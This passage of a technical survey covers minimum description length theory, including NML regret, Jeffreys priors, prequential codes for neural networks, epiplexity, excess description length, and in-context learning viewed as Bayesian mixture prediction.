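For long texts, both kinds of regret have simple approximations in terms of the Fisher information I(θ), which measures how quickly distributions become distinguishable as the parameter moves away from θ. For a coin, I(θ) is 1/(θ(1 − θ)), so a small change in θ is easier to detect near 0 or 1 than near ½. With k parameters, I(θ) is a k × k matrix. Grünwald gives the following expansions, where θ̂ is the best-fitting parameter and the remainders vanish as n grows.

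| Part of the regret | NML | Mixture with prior w |
|---|---|---|
| Length and number of parameters | (k/2) log₂(n/2π) | (k/2) log₂(n/2π) |
| Fisher information | log₂ ∫ √det I(θ) dθ | log₂ √det I(θ̂) |
| Prior | none | −log₂ w(θ̂) |

The mixture column comes from Laplace's approximation. With one parameter, the likelihood near θ̂ is shaped like a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√(n · I(θ̂)). Integrating the likelihood against the prior gives approximately p_θ̂(x) · w(θ̂) · √(2π / (n · I(θ̂))), and the negative logarithm of this gives the terms in the table. The integral in the NML column measures the size of the class in terms of distinguishable distributions, so it does not depend on how the class is parametrised.

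The two columns agree for every θ̂ if the prior is

w(θ) = √det I(θ) / ∫ √det I(θ′) dθ′,

which is the Jeffreys prior. Its numerator cancels the Fisher term at θ̂, and its denominator supplies the NML integral. For coins the integral is π, so both regrets approach ½ log₂(πn/2). Grünwald and Roos extend the match to luckiness functions: NML with a luckiness function v corresponds to a prior proportional to v(θ) · √det I(θ), provided its integral is finite.

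Under the uniform prior, the regret depends on the text even when n is large. It is about 0.65 bits below the NML regret when *a* and *b* are equally frequent, and above it when either token makes up less than about 11% of the text.

### Where the approximation fails

Laplace's approximation requires θ̂ to lie away from the ends of the parameter range. For a text of only *a*'s, θ̂ = 1, so half of the bell curve falls outside the range. The table shows the regret in bits for coin flips.

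| Tokens | NML, any text | Jeffreys mixture, 70% *a*'s | Jeffreys mixture, all *a*'s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.220 | 2.027 | 2.505 |
| 100 | 3.724 | 3.652 | 4.149 |
| 1,000 | 5.333 | 5.309 | 5.809 |

As the text gets longer, the difference between the mixture and NML disappears at 70% *a*'s, but approaches half a bit on all *a*'s, where the mixture's regret is close to ½ log₂(πn). The Jeffreys mixture is therefore asymptotically minimax only for texts whose θ̂ stays away from the boundary. Barron, Rissanen and Yu describe Xie and Barron's fix, which modifies the mixture near the boundary so that its worst-case regret approaches the minimax value on all texts.

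The NML expansion can also be inaccurate for short texts. For coins with θ between 0.4 and 0.6, the integral is 0.403, and the formula gives a regret of −0.98 bits at ten tokens, while the true value is 0.597 bits. Even at 1,000 tokens, the formula gives 2.35 bits instead of about 2.60, because it leaves out the texts whose fraction of *a*'s lies outside the range. Grünwald warns that the expansion generally requires far fewer parameters than observations, so the expansion gives no direct estimate for a network with billions of weights.

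A further condition is that θ̂ alone determines how sharply the likelihood peaks, as it does in exponential families. In other classes, such as mixtures of normal distributions, two texts with the same θ̂ can produce peaks of different widths, and the Jeffreys prior can match only one of them. If the source also lies outside the class, the two code lengths may differ by a constant number of bits however long the text is. Barron, Roos and Watanabe report that earlier work solved this problem by adding a small mixture over a slightly larger class.

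Where the conditions hold, the Jeffreys prior is asymptotically minimax for redundancy as well as regret, which *Extendable MDL* (2013) calls one of the main results of the field. Minimax redundancy and minimax regret still differ by a constant. For normal distributions with unknown means, Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, give the difference as ½ log₂ e, or 0.72 bits, per parameter. The best fit in hindsight saves this much on average over the true source because it adapts to chance variation in the data.

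### Exact agreement

For a finite text, a Jeffreys mixture can be exactly minimax only if its regret is the same on every text. Bartlett and colleagues turn this into a condition on one-parameter exponential families. The integral

∫ exp(−n · D(p_θ̂‖p_θ)) · √I(θ) dθ

must have the same value for every θ̂. The exponential is the likelihood of θ relative to that of θ̂, so the integral compares the unnormalised Jeffreys mixture with the best fit. Normal distributions with a known variance satisfy the condition: their Fisher information is constant and the divergence depends only on the distance between θ̂ and θ, so moving θ̂ shifts the whole integrand without changing its area.

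Up to a change of variable, only two other families pass this test: the gamma family and the Tweedie family of order 3/2, which describes non-negative quantities that are often exactly zero, such as daily rainfall. With the earlier one, they make up the three horizon-independent families of the previous section. The Jeffreys priors of all three have infinite total weight, so the Bayesian and minimax answers agree only after some initial data, usually one observation. The coin-flip family is not one of the three, as its unequal regrets of 2.027 and 2.505 bits confirm.

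Exact agreement is much more common if the weights may change with the horizon and may be negative. The theorem of Barron, Roos and Watanabe on such weights follows from linear algebra. If the statistic that summarises a text has M possible values, each member of the class corresponds to a list of M probabilities. Any M linearly independent lists can be combined to produce any other list, including the list of best likelihoods, but some of the weights in the combination may be negative.

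Their three-source example shows why negative weights can be unavoidable. The sources assign the values 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities (½, ½, 0), (0, ½, ½) and (2/7, 3/7, 2/7). The highest probability any source gives each value is ½, so NML gives each value 1/3. Every source gives the value 2 a probability of at least 3/7, so any average of them does too and cannot match NML. The ordinary mixture with the lowest worst-case regret uses only the last source. Its regret is 0.807 bits, compared with 0.585 for NML, so requiring a genuine prior adds 0.222 bits to the worst-case regret.

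The weights are not unique either. For coins, Barron, Roos and Watanabe solved for them on two grids of n + 1 values of θ. On an evenly spaced grid, some weights are negative once there are ten or more tokens, and the weights become very large as n grows. On a grid spaced according to the Jeffreys prior, the weights are nearly equal except at the two ends, where they are larger and where the Jeffreys mixture has too much regret.

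### Training sets, wrong models and long memories

Language models learn from a large corpus and then predict fresh text. Bondaschi and Gastpar model this with n training batches and one test batch, all of the same length and from the same source, and count only the loss on the test batch. The minimax redundancy is again a capacity, the largest information that the test batch can add about θ once the training data are known. The optimal predictor is a mixture weighted by the posterior after training. For coins whose probability of heads is not close to 0 or 1, the redundancy approaches ½ log₂(1 + 1/n) bits, which is 0.076 bits after nine batches and 0.007 after 99. This is the difference between the redundancy of learning from n + 1 batches and that of learning from n.

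The best prior depends on what the predictor must predict. If only one token follows the training data, adding ½ to each count is no longer optimal. Fogel and Feder report that the minimax regret for m possible tokens is then about (m − 1)/2N nats, where N counts the training tokens and the test token together. Adding ¾ to each count, with adjustments at the edges, achieves this. Under their leave-one-out criterion, which applies to arbitrary data, the minimax regret is twice as large. Bondaschi and Gastpar find that if an opponent can choose the training data freely, the worst-case regret on the test batch is as large as with no training.

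Vituri and Feder drop the assumption that the source belongs to the class. They let the source come from a larger set Φ and still compare the predictor with the best member of the original class. The minimax regret for a whole text, first derived in earlier work, is

max over priors π on Φ of [I_π − average divergence of the source from the class].

A source outside the class can raise the formula's value only if it adds more information than the penalty subtracts. The formula gives the ordinary capacity when Φ equals the class and the NML regret when Φ contains every distribution. In the two-source example, the value rises from the capacity to the NML regret if the opponent may also use a source that always emits *b*, whose divergence from the class is one bit. Putting weight 2/3 on always-*a* and 1/3 on always-*b* gives 0.918 bits of information minus a penalty of 0.333, or 0.585 bits.

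If Φ contains all sources with independent, identically distributed observations, the regret usually stays close to the capacity of the original class together with a small neighbourhood around it. Vituri and Feder prove a similar result for a fixed training set. In one example with infinitely many possible parameters, however, every neighbourhood of the class has a capacity of order log² n, while the class itself has a capacity of order log n.

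*Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction* (Aggarwal, 2026) shows that a source with unlimited memory can be learned, even though the usual regret of ½ log₂ n bits per parameter suggests otherwise. The source produces a binary event whose log-odds are a weighted sum of all past inputs, each a random +1 or −1. Each weight is unknown but lies between −r and r, where r can vary with the input's age and the sum of these bounds is finite. Under a mixture with Gaussian priors, a weight that affects n′ predictions adds at most ½ log₂(1 + n′r²) bits of regret. For 1,000 predictions, that is 4.98 bits if r = 1 but only 0.07 bits if r = 0.01. A lower bound based on mutual information shows that no predictor can improve on the total by more than a constant factor, which depends on the sum of the bounds. If the bounds shrink exponentially with age, the total regret grows only as log²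 n.

### A guarantee or a belief?

The redundancy-capacity theorem yields a prior without using anyone's beliefs. On the MDL view, such a prior is only a means of obtaining a guarantee, and the results above favour that view. The same two sources receive weights of 3/5 and 2/5 when minimising worst-case redundancy but 1/3 and 2/3 when minimising worst-case regret, although the information about them is the same. Different sets of weights can produce identical NML predictions, and a weight of −2/3 cannot be a degree of belief. Aggarwal's Gaussian priors also put weight on values that the problem rules out.

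The Jeffreys prior also depends on how the data are collected, although a belief about a coin should not depend on when we plan to stop tossing it. If the coin is tossed a fixed number of times, the prior is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). If it is tossed until the first *b*, the prior is proportional to 1/(√θ · (1 − θ)), which cannot be normalised.

The prior can be read as the belief of someone who knows little beforehand. Harold Jeffreys proposed his prior for situations without useful prior knowledge, and it gives the same answer whether a coin is described by its probability or by its odds. The least favourable prior also maximises the information that the data are expected to provide, which is a reasonable way to express ignorance. Decision theory gives priors a role even for people who want only guarantees. Barron, Roos and Watanabe note that unless a predictor is a Bayesian mixture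 or one of certain limits of such mixtures, its redundancy can be reduced for some sources without being increased for others.

That last argument shows that a good predictor behaves as if it had a prior, but not which prior anyone should believe. The theorem proves a guarantee, and interpreting the prior as a belief requires the further premise that ignorance means expecting to learn as much as possible. The common objection that guarantees prepare for an unlikely worst case has little force in smooth classes, because Barron, Rissanen and Yu show that no code can do much better than the Jeffreys mixture except on a set of sources that has small probability under the Jeffreys prior.

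With little data, the choice between the minimax mixture and one weighted by personal belief can matter more. In the two-source example, suppose someone is 90% confident that source 1 will produce the token. Under that belief, a mixture with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 has an expected redundancy of 0.186 bits, compared with 0.322 bits for the minimax mixture. If source 2 produces the token instead, the redundancy is 1.198 bits for the personal mixture and still 0.322 bits for the minimax mixture.

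## Prequential codes: charging a network for what it had to learn

Nobody can compute a Bayesian mixture or NML exactly for a network with billions of weights. A prequential (short for "predictive sequential") code needs only a rule for learning from data. It predicts each item with a model trained on the earlier items and adds up the losses. Rissanen and Dawid each published the idea in 1984.

If θ̂ₜ₋₁ stands for the parameters that the learning rule produces from the first t − 1 items, the code length is

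L_preq(x₁…xₙ) = Σₜ −log₂ p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁; θ̂ₜ₋₁).

The chain rule combines these predictions into one distribution over whole texts, so a code with this length exists. At each step, a Bayesian mixture averages over the whole model class, whereas a plug-in code uses one fitted member.

The obvious choice for θ̂ is the member that best fits the earlier items. *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (2020) calls the resulting code the maximum likelihood plug-in code. This code fails at the third token of *aabaaabaab*. After *aa*, the best coin has θ = 1, so *b* has probability zero and takes infinitely many bits. A model fitted to raw word counts fails in the same way on the first word it has not seen. Adding one to each count fixes the coin code and gives the Laplace rule. For coins, the plug-in code is then identical to a mixture, but in most classes the two differ.

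Neural networks normally give every label a probability above zero, so the loss stays finite. But a network trained for too long on ten images can give the correct label of the eleventh a very low probability, and that label may then take dozens of bits to encode. A prequential code therefore needs a training procedure that works tolerably well with very little data.

### How the receiver rebuilds the network

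*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) applied the code to image classification. Sender and receiver both have the images, but only the sender has the labels. The procedure for 50,000 images in ten categories is as follows.

1. The two parties agree on an architecture, a training algorithm, a stopping rule and a random seed, which fixes the initial weights and all other random choices.
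2. The sender encodes the first ten labels with a uniform code, at log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits each.
3. The receiver decodes them. Both parties train the network on these ten examples and obtain identical weights.
4. The sender encodes the next ten labels with the trained network's probabilities. The receiver decodes them, and both parties retrain on all twenty examples before moving on to the next twenty labels.

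The training data doubles each round, so 13 rounds are enough. Retraining after every label would take 49,999 rounds. The block-wise code is usually somewhat longer, because the network that predicts the last label of a block was not trained on the earlier labels in that block.

At the end, the receiver has the trained network, although the sender never transmitted any weights. Besides the encoded labels, the receiver needs only the training program, whose length hardly depends on the number of weights. But the receiver has to repeat all the training, with arithmetic that exactly matches the sender's.

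### Three ways to pay for a deep network

Blier and Ollivier compared this code with two-part and variational codes on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. The figures are in thousands of bits and cover the labels only.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
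| Two-part, compressed network | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Two-part, few adjustable numbers | over 9.3 | over 92.8 |
| Variational | 22.2 or 24.1 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The two-part figures are lower bounds because they count only the weights, not the labels. Even so, the first two are longer than the uniform code, which involves no learning. The third comes from restricting training to a small random subspace of the weights. For MNIST that leaves 290 numbers to send, but the network gets only 90% of test images right.

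A variational code avoids sending precise weights. The sender and receiver agree on a prior α over the weights, and the sender chooses a distribution β, typically a Gaussian with independent weights. The code length is D(β‖α) plus the average loss of networks drawn from β. This is longer than the Bayesian mixture code by the divergence between β and the true posterior. Blier and Ollivier report two variational code lengths for MNIST, each more than five times the prequential length.

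The prequential code takes 0.07 bits per label on MNIST and 0.91 on CIFAR-10. The best CIFAR-10 network it selected got 93.3% of test images right, compared with at most 66.5% for the best variational one. Prequential length measures generalisation because every label is new to the network that predicts it. A 2026 theorem links prequential regret to generalisation more formally.

The size of the gap between the variational and prequential codes was unexpected, because two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes differ only by a constant in smooth classes that contain the source. Deep networks do not meet the conditions for that result. Blier and Ollivier could not say why the variational code did so badly. The optimisation might have been imperfect, or independent Gaussians might approximate the posterior poorly. The exact Bayesian code might also be longer than the prequential one, in which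 case a better approximation would not close the gap.

Random labels show why the losses must come from predictions made before the network trains on the labels. A large network can memorise random labels and reach a training loss near zero, but no code can average fewer than 3.32 bits per label.

Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022), in *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, shortened the codes further by training one network continuously instead of restarting it for each block. They tested the network on each new batch of examples, then used the batch to adjust how confident the predictions were, and finally trained the weights on it, while continuing to replay earlier examples. Converted from nats, the code length fell to 3.0 thousand bits on MNIST and 31.9 thousand on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, it fell from 4.8 to 2.8 million bits. Restarting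 from scratch gave shorter codes only on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, and only with a very large amount of computation.

### A pretraining run is a code

In single-pass pretraining of a language model, the training program computes the loss on each new batch with the current weights before updating them. A receiver could reproduce the predictions for a batch because they all use the weights from before the update, so the sum of the losses is a prequential code length for the corpus. If training repeats the corpus, only the losses from the first pass count. A trained model also accumulates a prequential code length as it reads a prompt, although its weights stay fixed.

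Part of the total reflects the unpredictability of the text, and part reflects the fact that the model started out knowing nothing. For illustration, suppose the loss on item t is

L(t) = E + 100 t^(−1/2) bits,

where E is the level that the loss approaches as training continues. Over n items, the second term adds up to about 200√n, or 200,000 bits for a million items. After a million items the loss is still 0.1 bits above E, which amounts to 100,000 bits over the whole corpus. The other 100,000 bits lie above the final loss.

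If the receiver already had the final model, the sender could encode the corpus in 100,000 fewer bits than the prequential code used. Blier and Ollivier therefore interpret this difference as the information that the trained weights contain about the data. On a graph of loss against items, the difference is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

The growth of this curve is quite unlike the (k/2) log₂ n of a smooth class with k parameters. That regret corresponds to an excess loss of k/(2t ln 2) bits on item t, which falls as 1/t instead of 1/√t. With k = 20,000, the two totals are almost equal at a million items:

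| | 100 t^(−1/2) curve | 20,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bits above E | 200,000 | 199,000 |
| Bits above the final loss | 100,000 | 185,000 |
| Extra bits above E in the next million items | 83,000 | 10,000 |

After a million items, the parametric learner has nearly finished learning, whereas the other still has a lot to learn. If the excess loss over E falls as t^(−β), with β between 0 and 1, the area between the curve and the final loss is a fraction β of the total accumulated excess. When β is 0.1, that area includes only a tenth of the excess, because the final model has not yet learned the rest.

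Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, used the area to predict what networks learn from different amounts of data. Their networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digit's shape, the colour and a small watermark all gave clues. For each clue, they trained a network on data in which only that clue was informative, and took the area above the network's final loss as the description length of a model that uses the clue. They then added the code length of N labels under that model and calculated the N at which a more complex clue would give a shorter total length.

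Ordinary networks trained on all the clues switched between them at close to the predicted amounts of data, with a correlation of 0.976 across the tested configurations. With little data, networks relied on colour, which is easy to learn but misleading when its link to the answer changes, and with more data they used shape. In a second set-up, still more data led them from shape to the watermarks, which were more predictive in training but equally unreliable outside the training conditions. A shorter description of the training data therefore did not always produce a model that worked under new conditions. The switches were more gradual than the theory predicts, because a real network can combine clues.

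### Epiplexity

The area above the final loss depends on how much a learner can extract from data with the computing power it has. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turned this dependence into a definition. For a random dataset X and a time limit T, consider every program P that can sample from a distribution and evaluate its probabilities within T steps. Let P* be the one that minimises

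|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. This is the two-part code with a time limit. The *epiplexity* of X is |P*|, the length of the best model, and its *time-bounded entropy* is the second term, the expected length of the data given that model.

The time limit matters most for pseudorandom numbers. A short program can turn a 100-bit seed into a million digits that no feasible test can distinguish from coin tosses. The digits have low Kolmogorov complexity, because the program and the seed describe them completely. But to an observer with realistic computing power, they have almost maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. The theoretical results are weaker for data with high epiplexity. Assuming that one-way functions exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that some data have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as log n, a lower bound far below the power-law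 growth they estimate for natural data.

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train networks of different sizes and look for the shortest total description within a computing budget. The simplest way to estimate the length of a trained network is to measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss. They call this a heuristic because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the result may not be a bound. The estimate also doesn't guarantee that some program can rebuild the network within the time limit.

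Requential coding, which is more rigorous than the prequential estimate, trains a student network on synthetic tokens that a teacher network generates. At each step, the sender needs about D(teacher‖student) bits to tell the receiver which tokens the teacher produced. These bits add up to the length of an explicit code for the student. Computing that length typically takes two to ten times as long as ordinary training. The prequential estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. The prequential estimate is therefore better for comparing datasets than for stating how many bits a model contains.

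One experiment used cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbours. The networks saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. Programs for three of these rules were practically the same length, but they produced data with very different amounts of learnable structure. Rule 15 produces simple repeating patterns, which the networks learned at once, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30 the loss never fell, which means maximal entropy and no measurable epiplexity. Rule 54 produces moving structures that are partly predictable, and the loss fell slowly throughout training, giving high epiplexity.

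A second experiment used the same chess games in two formats, with the final board placed either after the moves or before them. Working out the board from the moves is easy, but inferring the moves from the board is hard. The board-first format had higher entropy and higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, models trained on it matched the others at chess puzzles and were much more accurate at judging which side was ahead.

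Finzi and colleagues also compared web text, chess games and small images. Text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest, and over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. They suggest that text's high epiplexity helps explain why training on it transfers to so many other tasks. The evidence for that is limited, since epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns but not whether another task needs it. Encoding images as coarser tokens raised their epiplexity considerably, so the ranking depends partly on how the data is encoded.

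More computing power usually raises epiplexity, but not always. In another experiment with rule 54, networks with small budgets learned more shortcuts for predicting the final row as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, a network that worked through the intermediate steps did better. The estimated epiplexity then dropped abruptly, probably because simulating the rule takes a much shorter description than the collection of shortcuts.

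### Excess description length

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned a great deal, and a similar measure can estimate how much it adds. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define the excess description length of n training examples as

EDL = L_preq − n · L_test,

where L_test is the final model's average loss on held-out examples. Using held-out loss prevents memorised training examples from counting as knowledge. On the illustrative curve above, EDL is 100,000 bits, the same as the area, provided that held-out loss equals the final loss on new training items.

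EDL cannot be negative on average if no training step raises the expected loss on new data, but it can be negative if training continues until the model overfits. For random labels, EDL is zero as long as the model's predictions stay close to uniform.

The measure is meant to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an existing ability from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. If the model already contains several candidate rules for a task, a single example may identify the right one. For a Bayesian learner with 1,024 equally weighted rules, a label that only one rule predicts has a probability of 1/1,024. Encoding that label takes 10 bits, even if there are only two possible labels, and seeing it identifies the rule. An ability with many separate components requires examples of each.

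*Bits That Count*, a 2026 study, tested the distinction on language models of several families and sizes, using tasks that included arithmetic, reading comprehension and multi-step reasoning. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large fraction of a model's maximum performance. Controlled experiments linked the difference to what the model had already learned about the task. Poor performance before fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence in safety testing that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

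Low EDL still needs careful interpretation. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model may first learn the expected answer format, which lowers the loss without adding ability, so they recommend scoring only the answer itself. Because EDL is an average, rare but important changes can also have little effect on it. A rule that saves one bit on 1% of inputs lowers the average loss by only 0.01 bits per example.

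### When no model in the class is right

A mixture keeps its regret bound even when the class does not contain the source, but plug-in codes are less robust to this. Grünwald and Steven de Rooij analysed the problem in 2005, and de Rooij (2008), *Minimum Description Length Model Selection*, has a chapter on it.

Suppose, as a simple example, that every model in the class is a normal distribution with variance 1 and only the mean is unknown, while the actual data have variance σ². After t observations, the plug-in code predicts the next one with a normal distribution centred on their average. The expected squared error of that average as an estimate of the true mean is σ²/t, which adds an expected σ²/(2t ln 2) bits to the code length of the next observation. Over n observations, the total number of extra bits therefore grows as (σ²/2) log₂ n.

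A mixture with a flat prior has the same centre, but its predictive variance is 1 + 1/t instead of 1. The extra variance accounts for uncertainty about the mean and puts the prediction outside the class. The mixture's expected loss exceeds the best member's by exactly ½ log₂((t + 1)/t) bits, whatever the value of σ². The table gives the expected excess over the 999 observations after the first.

| Actual variance | Plug-in code, bits | Mixture, bits |
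|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.35 | 4.98 |
| 1 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| 4 | 21.60 | 4.98 |

The plug-in code can thus have several times the mixture's excess code length when the data vary more than the class allows for, though it does better when they vary less. This matters when comparing model classes, because the plug-in code's complexity penalty is no longer the usual ½ log₂ n per parameter. In de Rooij's experiments on choosing between Poisson and geometric distributions, where at least one class is always wrong, the plug-in criterion performed poorly.

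### The catch-up problem

A flexible model may predict badly at first and well later, but its total code length still includes the early losses. Consider a text in which 60% of the tokens are *a*. A fair-coin model uses 1 bit per token. The Krichevsky-Trofimov rule has to learn the bias, so its code length after n tokens is about 0.971n + ½ log₂(πn/2). From about token 25 onwards, it predicts better than the fair coin, adding less than 1 bit per token, but its total code length remains longer until about token 133.

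This delay is the central problem in *The Momentum Problem in MDL and Bayesian Prediction* (van Erven, 2006). Ordinary MDL selects the model with the shorter total code length so far, and a Bayesian mixture weights the two models by the same totals. Between tokens 25 and 133, MDL still selects the fair coin and the mixture still gives it more weight, although the other model already predicts better.

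The lag can be much longer for networks. On CIFAR-10, Blier and Ollivier's best network predicted new labels better than the uniform code after about 1,000 images, but its total code length exceeded the uniform code's until about 5,000.

The switch distribution, which van Erven developed with Grünwald and de Rooij, addresses the problem by averaging over sequences of models, like the switching method that Veness and colleagues used in context trees. One possible sequence uses the fair coin for 25 tokens and the adaptive rule after that. Switching would not shorten the code here, because the adaptive rule is only about 2 bits behind at token 25 and specifying one of 133 positions takes about 7 bits.

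Switching can save far more when the lag is thousands of bits. Blier and Ollivier used a simpler version, in which the sender picks the best of four models for each block and transmits the choice. This adds at most two bits per block, and it shortened the CIFAR-10 code from 45.3 to 34.6 thousand bits. Choosing only how long to train a single network gave almost the same result, 34.9 thousand bits. Most of the avoidable loss therefore came from training too long on small amounts of data rather than from using too large a network.

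Early losses can also be useful evidence. Bornschein and colleagues superimposed three handwritten digits in red, green and blue, and labelled each image with the red digit. After training on 100,000 examples, networks that saw one, two or all three colours performed about equally well on held-out images. The prequential code favoured the red-only network by about 430 bits, mostly because the others took longer to learn which digit mattered. Someone who only wants the best prediction of the next image can ignore this difference, but it is the most informative evidence in the losses about which inputs determine the label.

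### The length belongs to the learner

A prequential code length depends on the training procedure as well as the data. Bornschein and colleagues changed the training of one CIFAR-10 network by adjusting its confidence, softening the target labels and standardising some of its weights. Together, these changes shortened the code by 28%, although the data were the same and the architecture was almost unchanged. A higher learning rate may lower the final loss but increase the losses along the way, so the procedure with the shortest code need not produce the best final model.

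Trying many settings and reporting the shortest code is legitimate if the sender also tells the receiver which setting produced it. Identifying one of 250 settings takes only 8 bits. The network's starting point can affect the code length far more. If both parties already have a pretrained model, the code length excludes the bits needed to describe its weights, so it cannot be compared directly with that of a network trained from scratch.

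A network's losses also depend on the order of the data, whereas coin models give every ordering of the same tokens the same probability. When the data is randomly shuffled, the order only adds noise, and averaging over several orders reduces it. A systematic order can change the result itself, as with the two chess formats. Finzi and colleagues also cite earlier findings that language models compress English better from left to right than in reverse.

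## Learning from context as Bayesian prediction

A trained language model uses the earlier tokens of a prompt to improve its predictions of later ones, although its weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. Because training minimises log loss, an ideal network trained on texts from many different sources would predict with a Bayesian mixture of those sources.

### The training loss identity

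Suppose that a random draw selects a source θ with probability w(θ), the source generates one text x with probability p_θ(x), and the next text starts with a new draw. The network sees the texts but never learns which source produced them. Over many draws, the text x appears with probability Σ_θ w(θ) · p_θ(x), which is the Bayesian mixture p_w(x). The expected loss of a network q is therefore its cross-entropy relative to the mixture:

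E[−log₂ q(x)] = Σ_x p_w(x) · (−log₂ q(x)) = H(p_w) + D(p_w‖q).

H(p_w) is the mixture's own expected loss, which training cannot change. The divergence is zero, its minimum, only if q gives every text the same probability as the mixture. A network that reaches the lowest possible loss therefore has the same distribution over texts as the mixture, whatever computation it uses internally. By the chain rule, its next-token probabilities also equal the mixture's after every prefix that can occur.

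The mixture's loss consists of the average entropy of the sources plus I_w, the information that a text provides about its source. For example, take texts of two tokens from coins that give *a* with probability 0.2 or 0.8, each equally often. A network that ignores the context and always gives *a* probability ½ has a loss of 2 bits:

| Part of the loss | Bits |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the coin | 1.44 |
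| Not knowing which coin it is | 0.46 |
| Divergence of the network from the mixture | 0.10 |

Training can remove only the last part. Each text has a freshly drawn source, so the weights cannot store the source of the next text. They can store only what all the texts share, which is the family of sources and its prior. After ten *a*'s, a perfect network trained on these two coins gives another *a* a probability of 0.800. If the training coins had biases spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the network would learn a different prior and, for the same prompt, give the Laplace rule's probability of 0.917.

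### Measuring the gap to the mixture

*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) reviews the short history of the idea that networks acquire such a mixture. In 2022, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues explained in-context learning as inference about a hidden concept behind the prompt. In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs on random tree sources and matched the loss of context tree weighting. Ezra Edelman and colleagues trained Transformers on random Markov chains. The networks first predicted uniformly, then from token frequencies, and finally from what had followed the current token earlier in the text. Ruida Zhou and colleagues constructed a Transformer that computes context tree weighting exactly.

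In Edelman's chains, the tokens that follow *a* reveal nothing about what follows *b*. Feder and Urbanke studied sources in which one context does provide information about another, and measured in bits how close Transformers come to the exact mixture. They used six families:

- *Coins*, with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, or a bias drawn uniformly.
- *Pairs with a known encoding.* Each of 64 tokens stands for a pair of symbols with eight values each. The two symbols follow independent Markov chains, and the table that links tokens to pairs is the same in every text.
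- *Pairs with a hidden encoding.* There are 16 tokens for pairs with two and eight values, and the table changes with every text.
- *A uniform base.* Each of 64 tokens has its own distribution for the next token. These distributions have only their degree of concentration in common.
- *A shared base.* The 64 distributions are all distortions of one hidden list of token frequencies, so every token helps to predict what follows every other.
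- *A pooled family*, in which each text comes from one of the three families with 64 tokens.

A parameter called depth controls how strongly the next-token distributions concentrate on a few tokens. Feder and Urbanke computed the mixture from the family and prior, without using any network. They summed over 259,459,200 distinguishable tables for the hidden encoding and used numerical integration and sampling for the shared base.

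The hidden encoding was the hardest test, because a predictor must work out from each text which tokens share a symbol. The table gives the redundancy (Feder and Urbanke call it regret) of the next-token forecast after 1,024 tokens. The last column sums the gap to the mixture over all 1,024 predictions. Paired numbers come from two training runs.

| Predictor | Training texts, millions | Redundancy, bits | Total gap, bits |
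|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mixture | – | 0.0378 | 0 |
| Mixture that ignores the pairs | – | 0.124 | – |
| 2 layers | 6.4 | 0.1430, 0.1335 | 108.4, 105.4 |
| 2 layers | 25.6 | 0.1283, 0.1199 | 99.8, 98.6 |
| 4 layers | 25.6 | 0.1067, 0.0563 | 88.8, 37.2 |
| 8 layers | 25.6 | 0.0402, 0.0397 | 9.6, 8.5 |

The two-layer networks did about as well as a mixture that treats the 16 tokens as an ordinary Markov chain. Eight layers removed nearly all of the excess. The two four-layer runs differ by a factor of almost two, so the outcome also depends on randomness in training. Because the exact mixture is not given the table, it loses 27.50 bits over the whole text, just under the general bound of log₂ 259,459,200, or 27.95 bits.

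Small networks were enough when the structure was visible in the tokens. For the known encoding, two layers came within 0.009 bits of the mixture after 1,024 tokens. The shared base again needed eight layers, with gaps below 0.0052 bits after 256 and 1,024 tokens. For the pooled family, four-layer networks were within 0.0052 bits after only four tokens. For coins, networks also gained about as much from a more specific prior as the exact mixtures did. On coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, training on just those two biases rather than on uniform biases saved 2.293 bits over 256 predictions, compared with 2.290 bits for the exact mixtures.

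The remaining error was largest in the middle of a text. For the hidden encoding, the gap with eight layers was 0.022 to 0.025 bits after 256 tokens but only about 0.002 after 1,024. Feder and Urbanke suggest that averaging over tables is hardest when the evidence has narrowed the possibilities, but not yet to a single table.

More data help little when a network cannot represent the mixture well. Four times as many texts reduced the two-layer network's gap only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits, whereas doubling the data more than halved the eight-layer network's gap. In *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026) prove a related result for in-context linear regression with squared loss. Some one-layer networks, however wide, fall behind the Bayesian predictor by an amount that grows at least as fast as √T over T predictions.

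### Four tests beyond the learning curve

Two predictors with similar average loss may behave differently in unfamiliar conditions, so Feder and Urbanke used the mixture to predict how the trained networks would respond to four further tests.

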